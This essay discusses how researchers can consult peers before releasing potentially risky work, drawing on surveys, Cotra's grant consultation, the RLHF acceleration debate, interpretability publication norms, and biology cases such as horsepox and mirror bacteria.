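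The researcher should therefore give the counts first, in a form like this:

> I invited 80 people and 40 replied. Eighteen said that release would make the world better, 14 said it would make the world worse, 2 said it would make no real difference and 6 could not say. Eleven of the 14 who said worse thought a seizure of power was the most likely route to catastrophe, as did 3 of the 18 who said better.

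A chart of the sizes can follow, with each answer shown as a dot so that an estimate of −80 remains visible.

With 40 answers she can't measure a minority precisely. If 6 people say "worse", that is 15%, but the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 29%, even with a perfectly random sample from a large field. She would know that others agree with the peer who objected, but not how many.

### Who answers

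A *sampling frame* is the list of people a survey could have reached. O'Brien and colleagues had one because they invited 515 named researchers, about 10% of whom took part. Field emailed 1,090 people, and a similar share responded. AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through posts on two online forums, so its response rate is unknown.

A low response rate matters most when people's views affect whether they reply. Suppose the researcher invites 400 people, 40 reply, and 10 of those say "worse". That is 25% of replies, but if people who oppose release are half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among those invited is 40%. It could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of the other 360 would have said "worse", to 92.5%, if all of them would. If the same 40 replies had come from only 80 invitations, the range would be 12.5% to 62.5%. That is still wide, but she would learn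 more by following up with 80 carefully chosen people than by inviting another 320. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, which may be worth copying.

Inviting different people can reverse a survey's result. CaML's panel averaged +1.2 on its statement about s-risks, but voters on a forum averaged −1.2 on the same statement. A commenter pointed out that about half the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and CaML agreed that it should have made this clearer.

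Surveys of research areas tend to over-represent people who already work in them. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had written key papers on the areas surveyed, and asked them to rate the areas they knew best. This gets informed answers, but few people spend years on work they believe is harmful, and those who left a field for that reason may no longer count as experts. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people had favoured their own areas.

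Question 7 allows that check without names. The researcher should also draw at least half her list from outside the field of steering, including people who study misuse or the concentration of power, and report the two groups' answers separately. If 80% of those who build steering tools favour release and only 35% of the others do, a combined figure would depend mostly on how many of each group she invited.

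### Candour and strategy

Anonymity helps people give unpopular answers, but may not be enough. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person recalls an earlier survey in which he put 65% on things he expected many respected colleagues to put at 10%. He gave his real numbers, but felt uneasy about seeming weird, even though he thought the survey was anonymous. As with a panel, a third person should collect the replies and remove anything that might identify the respondents, such as job titles.

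Some people may exaggerate to get the result they want. A rival building a similar tool has a reason to answer "worse", as a friend does to answer "better". Neither can change the result of the sign question much, because each person counts once. But one extreme answer to the size question can shift the mean a lot, so the researcher should use medians there as well as means. She should also send each person a single-use link, so that an enthusiast can't forward the survey to 30 people who agree with him.

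As with a panel, the researcher should fix her decision rule in advance. But if she announces the rule, for example that the tool will stay private if a third of respondents answer "worse", opponents will know how many votes they need. She can instead give the rule to whoever is collecting the replies and publish it with the results.

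## Reported cases of researchers checking before they acted

In the summer of 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay researchers to measure what large language models can do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, since good measurements can attract investors and help developers improve their models. She thought the benefits outweighed this, but before acting she consulted 47 people who had worked full-time on catastrophic risk from AI for years.

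In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), Cotra published her email, the questions and a summary of the answers. (An RFP, or request for proposals, invites researchers to apply for grants.) She said in the email that she was checking whether a majority of informed and thoughtful people would want to stop the project. Of the 30 people who replied, 11 called it positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Cotra announced the grants on 10 November in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, although the one mild objection would have stopped them under a rule that let any respondent veto the project.

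Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the project, the opponents would have numbered 18 out of 47, or 38%, so their replies could not have changed the result. The choice of people is a bigger weakness. Cotra chose them herself, although she tried to include every major school of thought, and nobody named a missing one when she invited them to. She also worked for a large funder, said at the start of her email that she wanted to launch the project, and knew who had given which answer, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason to be encouraging.

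In his written answer, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but thought it would be bad if the money paid for a $5 million training run on game environments. He thought smaller projects that adjusted existing models for under $1 million were probably good. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that he had no idea whether the grants would help or hurt, because that depended on whether they led people to do measurements well or badly. Both judged the project by how Cotra would carry it out. She doesn't say whether she changed the grants in response.

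### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment method that critics accuse of doing harm. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on it at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

In his history of the project, he mentions several conversations about whether the method would work and how to test it, but none about harm. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments. When he joined OpenAI that year, he considered simulating the feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. There is no public record of anyone checking, before the first project, whether its success might do harm.

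Habryka made the commercial case against RLHF in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that profits from more useful models hasten dangerous ones. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and ChatGPT, released in late 2022. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and Habryka estimated that it had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

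Habryka added that he had been warning people about this for two years, including Christiano a few times. He recalled Christiano replying that if RLHF were so valuable commercially, more people with commercial motives would already be working on it, though he said he might be misremembering. These conversations are the closest thing on record to a check, but they came too late to affect the early work. Christiano had left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

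Christiano defends RLHF research by arguing that researchers can't easily study the hard problems of alignment until somebody has solved the basic ones, and that more ambitious methods use the same ingredients as RLHF. He also argues that other techniques would have done nearly as well commercially, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He doubts that holding back useful methods would delay powerful AI by much, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest in it more abruptly. He compares holding them back to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. His "wild guess" is that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

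Christiano's exchange with Habryka narrowed their disagreement. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, partly because he thought it referred to OpenAI alone. Habryka had meant all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. By that measure the increase was 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano then estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to 16 weeks. Their argument could have been much more useful if they had agreed several years earlier on what they were measuring.

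Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether a warning would have changed anything. Christiano believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have done something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and would probably have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

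Habryka soon suggested Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023, as a test. It had apparently not been trained with RLHF, and he thought it was too unreliable to make money. Christiano answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as much. One chatbot's behavior wasn't enough to determine whether the lack of RLHF or poor training was to blame.

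Companies have since kept training chatbots on human preferences, so Habryka was right that the method is commercially valuable. Researchers have also found simpler ways to use the same kind of feedback without reinforcement learning. This gives some support to Christiano's claim that substitutes would have appeared, although these methods built on RLHF, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had never tried RLHF.

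Even an exact figure for the weeks lost wouldn't show whether the work did more good than harm, because Habryka and Christiano disagreed about whether attention to AI was desirable. Habryka's greatest worry, besides the lost time, was that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. Christiano thought that alerting the world to AI a week sooner did no great harm and might even be good.

Christiano concedes one error that an adviser might have caught. He had expected the methods that build on RLHF to start producing interesting results with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. He therefore thinks the most convincing criticism of his work is that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and done something else in the meantime. In 2018, a sceptical colleague could have questioned his forecast about model size without having any view on how AI might cause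 a catastrophe.

### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability research studies how a network produces its answers. It could reveal whether a system is deceiving its developers, but understanding a system also makes it easier to improve. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares writes that he still supports the research, but he wants researchers not to publish insights that could significantly advance AI capabilities. He suggests that they share these insights within a network of people committed not to use them that way, and accepts that this would slow the research down.

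*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines two papers on new language model designs that drew on interpretability research. Its author thinks the papers probably won't bring advanced AI much closer, but takes them as evidence of a real danger that interpretability research could, and as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability work. According to a comment on the case study, alarm on Twitter about one of the papers led to a wider consultation. The commenter didn't think that paper should change anyone's mind much.

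That consultation was *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), in which Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked five people for their opinions:

| Respondent | Advice |
|---|---|
| "Richard" | Publish almost everything, since there are much bigger things to worry about |
| Stephen Casper | Judge each kind of work separately, and often avoid work that is too risky to publish |
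| "Lucius" | Prepare for secrecy now, because really useful interpretability could also greatly improve capabilities |
| Neel Nanda | Publish, and worry more about choosing good research in the first place |
| Nate Soares | Ideally, share results freely within a committed community but not outside it |

Hobbhahn and Chan found such opinions hard to combine, and printed them one after another. They themselves recommended showing work that might greatly improve capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. They also warned against being reassured by a record of harmless publications, because a few publications probably account for most of the effect. Someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

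The respondents disagreed less about existing work than the table suggests. Lucius thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still very bad. He thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand. Nanda also expected powerful methods to help with both alignment and capabilities. This was clearer from a follow-up question than from the original one. The follow-up was whether you would give the whole world a tool that explained every mechanism in a network in easily understood terms. A commenter who otherwise favoured publication called that case unclear.

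The steering tool is closer to that imagined tool than to an ordinary interpretability paper, because it already works. If the researcher asked her advisers whether alignment researchers should publish their methods, she could get five friendly answers that don't apply to her case.

Supporters of openness gave two main replies. The first was that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publishing helps the smaller field grow. The second was that tools improve when thousands of people use them, report faults and make small changes. One writer quoted in the discussion would rather have capabilities arrive six months early, with everyone able to inspect their models, than have the extra six months without those tools.

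The calls for secrecy were also hard to put into practice. James Payor, who thought some celebrated interpretability papers had probably done harm, wanted researchers to share work only within a trusted group. Another commenter asked how that would work outside a single organisation, and whether anyone had tried it. Payor could suggest nothing better than a single research group, and had no answer for people who work alone. A reader with a paper nearly ready for publication offered to send it first to the group that had reviewed the post, if someone would provide a link.

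More recent evidence doesn't settle the dispute. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a researcher at Stanford, credits the study of attention, a central component of language models, with many fundamental improvements. This seems to confirm the critics' fear, although much of that study was informal and some people wouldn't call it interpretability. But the author considers the improvements a success and wants more methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models.

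### What asking costs

In April 2023 a newcomer to alignment argued in a post that beginners should take more care before publishing. The newcomer wrote that people tell themselves an idea could matter for alignment while they are working on it, but conveniently decide it is probably too minor to do harm when they want to publish it. The newcomer was worried that a partly successful alignment method might prevent extinction but leave people or other beings to suffer instead, and so was showing a draft to someone more experienced.

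Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected. He thought that a beginner's work is very unlikely to affect anything, and that believing otherwise is useful mainly as motivation, while fear of doing accidental harm paralyses people and drives some out of the field. He added that asking a senior researcher for approval is stressful, and that he would publish fewer posts if he had to show each one to somebody like Chris Olah, a founder of interpretability research. He also pointed out that almost any comment on the internet is irreversible, so an argument for caution must also show that the harm would be large.

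The newcomer replied that this was reassuring about capabilities but not about suffering. In a note later added to the top of the post, they withdrew much of the argument. They now agreed with Nanda, said they had been too new to judge how dangerous a piece of research was, and thought that trying never to advance capabilities at all had held back their own progress. This is one person's experience, but a rare first-hand account of excessive caution from someone who had publicly argued for it.

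Requiring a check for all beginners would take a lot of senior researchers' time. Suppose that one first project in a thousand would do serious harm, that a check takes a senior researcher an hour, and that it catches half of the harmful projects. Catching one would take 2,000 checks, or about a year of senior work, plus any delay and worry for the 2,000 beginners. That could still be worthwhile if the harm were great enough. But if only one project in 100,000 were harmful, each catch would take a century of senior work. Nobody knows the true rate, and the dispute is largely about that number.

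The newcomer had a point about inexperience, since someone who can't judge whether an idea is dangerous also can't judge whether it needs checking. An easy compromise is for beginners to ask only when they have a specific reason to expect harm, or when experienced people have told them that their work is unusually good. Nanda made a similar suggestion, that anyone who has had that kind of feedback can ask the people who gave it.

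Another participant, who thought the alignment field might have done major harm by speeding up AI, agreed with Nanda about beginners. This participant worried instead about people who had been in the field for years and had made progress on the main problems. If so, a norm of asking one's seniors puts the burden on beginners, while the experienced researchers who most need a check have the fewest people above them to ask.

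The burden on advisers can also grow quickly. If 50 researchers each sent one project a month to the same five experts, and each reply took an hour, each expert would spend more than a working week every month replying. Cotra's survey would have taken only ten hours in total if the 30 people who replied spent 20 minutes each. The deadline for replies was 8 September, nine weeks before the grants opened, but she was also revising the plans during those weeks, so the survey may have caused little of the delay.

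Delay matters most when a project is useful and others are waiting for it. If the steering tool would help safety researchers find a dangerous fault, a month of consultation keeps it from them for a month. The risk of a leak also rises with the number of advisers. These drawbacks hardly change with the size of the project, which is a good reason to save wide consultation for the few projects that could do a great deal of harm.

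### How much review can achieve

In *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, the philosopher Bradford Saad tries to quantify the benefit of checking before acting. He imagines ten organisations, each wrong 10% of the time, deciding whether to make the treatment of AI systems a national political issue. If it is too early to do so, all ten hold back only about 35% of the time.

Saad then supposes that each organisation first looks for flaws in its own reasoning, which lowers the error rate to 7%, and then asks outsiders to do the same, which lowers it to 3%. The chance that all ten hold back rises to about 48% after the first step and 74% after the second.

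These improvements are assumptions, since nobody has measured how much review helps with questions like this. The calculation also treats the ten errors as independent, which they wouldn't be if the same outside reviewers advised all ten organisations.

Even with those generous assumptions, someone makes the mistake about a quarter of the time. For all ten to hold back 95% of the time, each would need an error rate of about 0.5%, which seems too low to achieve for a hard political judgment. If the ten instead voted, keeping their original error rate of 10% but going ahead only when at least six were in favour, they would make the mistake about once in 7,000 cases, provided that their errors really were independent. Saad recommends both reviewing and deciding together, and on these figures deciding together seems to matter more.

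He also suggests two questions that a lone researcher can answer in an afternoon: whether somebody else has already had the idea and, if so, why they didn't act on it. Perhaps nobody got round to it, or perhaps several people considered it and decided it would do harm. For the steering tool, she could ask two or three groups with similar skills whether they have built one and kept it private.

### One strong objection

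The opposite failure, the veto rule, is also called the "bureaucrat's curse". The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, used the phrase in a forum post of 10 May 2022, *EA and the current funding situation*. In a footnote, he thanked Nick Beckstead, who worked in grant-making, for it.

In the post, MacAskill says he has seen people ask for feedback on a plan, get one strong objection, and then feel that going ahead would be irresponsible, "even in cases where you should". No one has a formal veto, but the person with the plan would find it hard to defend ignoring a warning that came true. This fits the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, in which people avoided sole responsibility for a bad outcome.

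MacAskill names no project that anyone dropped, so readers can't judge whether the objectors were wrong. People who have repeated the phrase since mostly say they recognise the pattern. Examples are lacking partly because a researcher who abandons an idea has nothing to publish. She also may not want to embarrass the friend who objected or, if she believed the warning, to spread the idea by describing it. The people most likely to come forward are those who regret stopping, so even a good collection of such stories would exaggerate how often the objector was wrong.

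Jesse Clifton's resignation in 2025 became public, but it doesn't fit the pattern because he had come to doubt his group's work himself. A researcher working alone with the same doubts would have stopped, and few people would have heard about it.

MacAskill also thought that his community was generally too cautious and was managing the risk of harm well. The harmful projects he had heard about came mostly from people who didn't care what others thought, while those who worried about acting alone quickly changed course when they got feedback. The post was optimistic partly because of the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed six months later. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Fraud is different from an honest mistake about whether a project will help, so the case doesn't refute the point about lone objectors, but it is a reason to give little weight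 to an insider's impression that a community is handling its risks well.

MacAskill advises following the median opinion, not the most optimistic or the most pessimistic. He also notes that people get criticised for projects that go wrong but hardly ever for failing to start a good one. If the researcher shelves her tool, she can correct for this a little by keeping a private, dated note of what the tool did, what the objector expected to happen and how soon. If somebody else later releases a similar tool, she could compare the results with the prediction. The comparison would be rough, but most people who drop a project never get any evidence about whether they were right.

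### Horsepox and mirror bacteria

Biologists have faced similar decisions for longer. In 2016 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans built the horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered by mail, hoping to develop a safer vaccine. Horsepox is not known to harm people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics said the work showed others how to recreate the smallpox virus. The team published its methods in January 2018.

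Evans did consult others, although Lewis and colleagues use this case as their example of acting alone. He told his university and the Canadian authorities, and described the work to a World Health Organization committee more than a year before publication. The committee observed in its report that the authorities might not have fully appreciated the significance of what they were approving. The authorities had considered whether the rules allowed a laboratory to make a horse virus, which is a much narrower question than whether publishing the method would make the world safer.

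Journals then faced the unilateralist's curse. An author can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it, so the most permissive journal decides. At least two journals rejected this paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it, and *PLOS ONE*'s committee on dangerous research had judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. No one is known to have used the paper to make smallpox, but this is weak evidence that publishing it was right. If the chance of a disaster were 1% in each decade, the first decade would probably pass without one.

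Mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in every known organism, so immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists from fields including immunology, ecology and synthetic biology warned of this in the journal *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They advised that nobody should create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They saw no need to restrict work on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make useful drugs.

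Some of the authors had hoped to create mirror life themselves. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Her project is one of the few abandoned ones with a full public explanation. Specialists had examined each step of the argument, and the group invited critics to respond at public meetings the following year, so the outcome did not depend on a single objector.

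Several things made this consultation easier than one about the steering tool. The scientists could discuss the danger openly without giving anyone a working method. Nearly all of them feared the same kind of catastrophe, whereas the researcher's advisers fear different ones. They could propose a clear line between whole organisms and single molecules, which left most of the useful research unaffected. They also had time, because they thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. The researcher's tool already runs on her computer, but she could have had much the same conversation with her five peers before writing any of its code.
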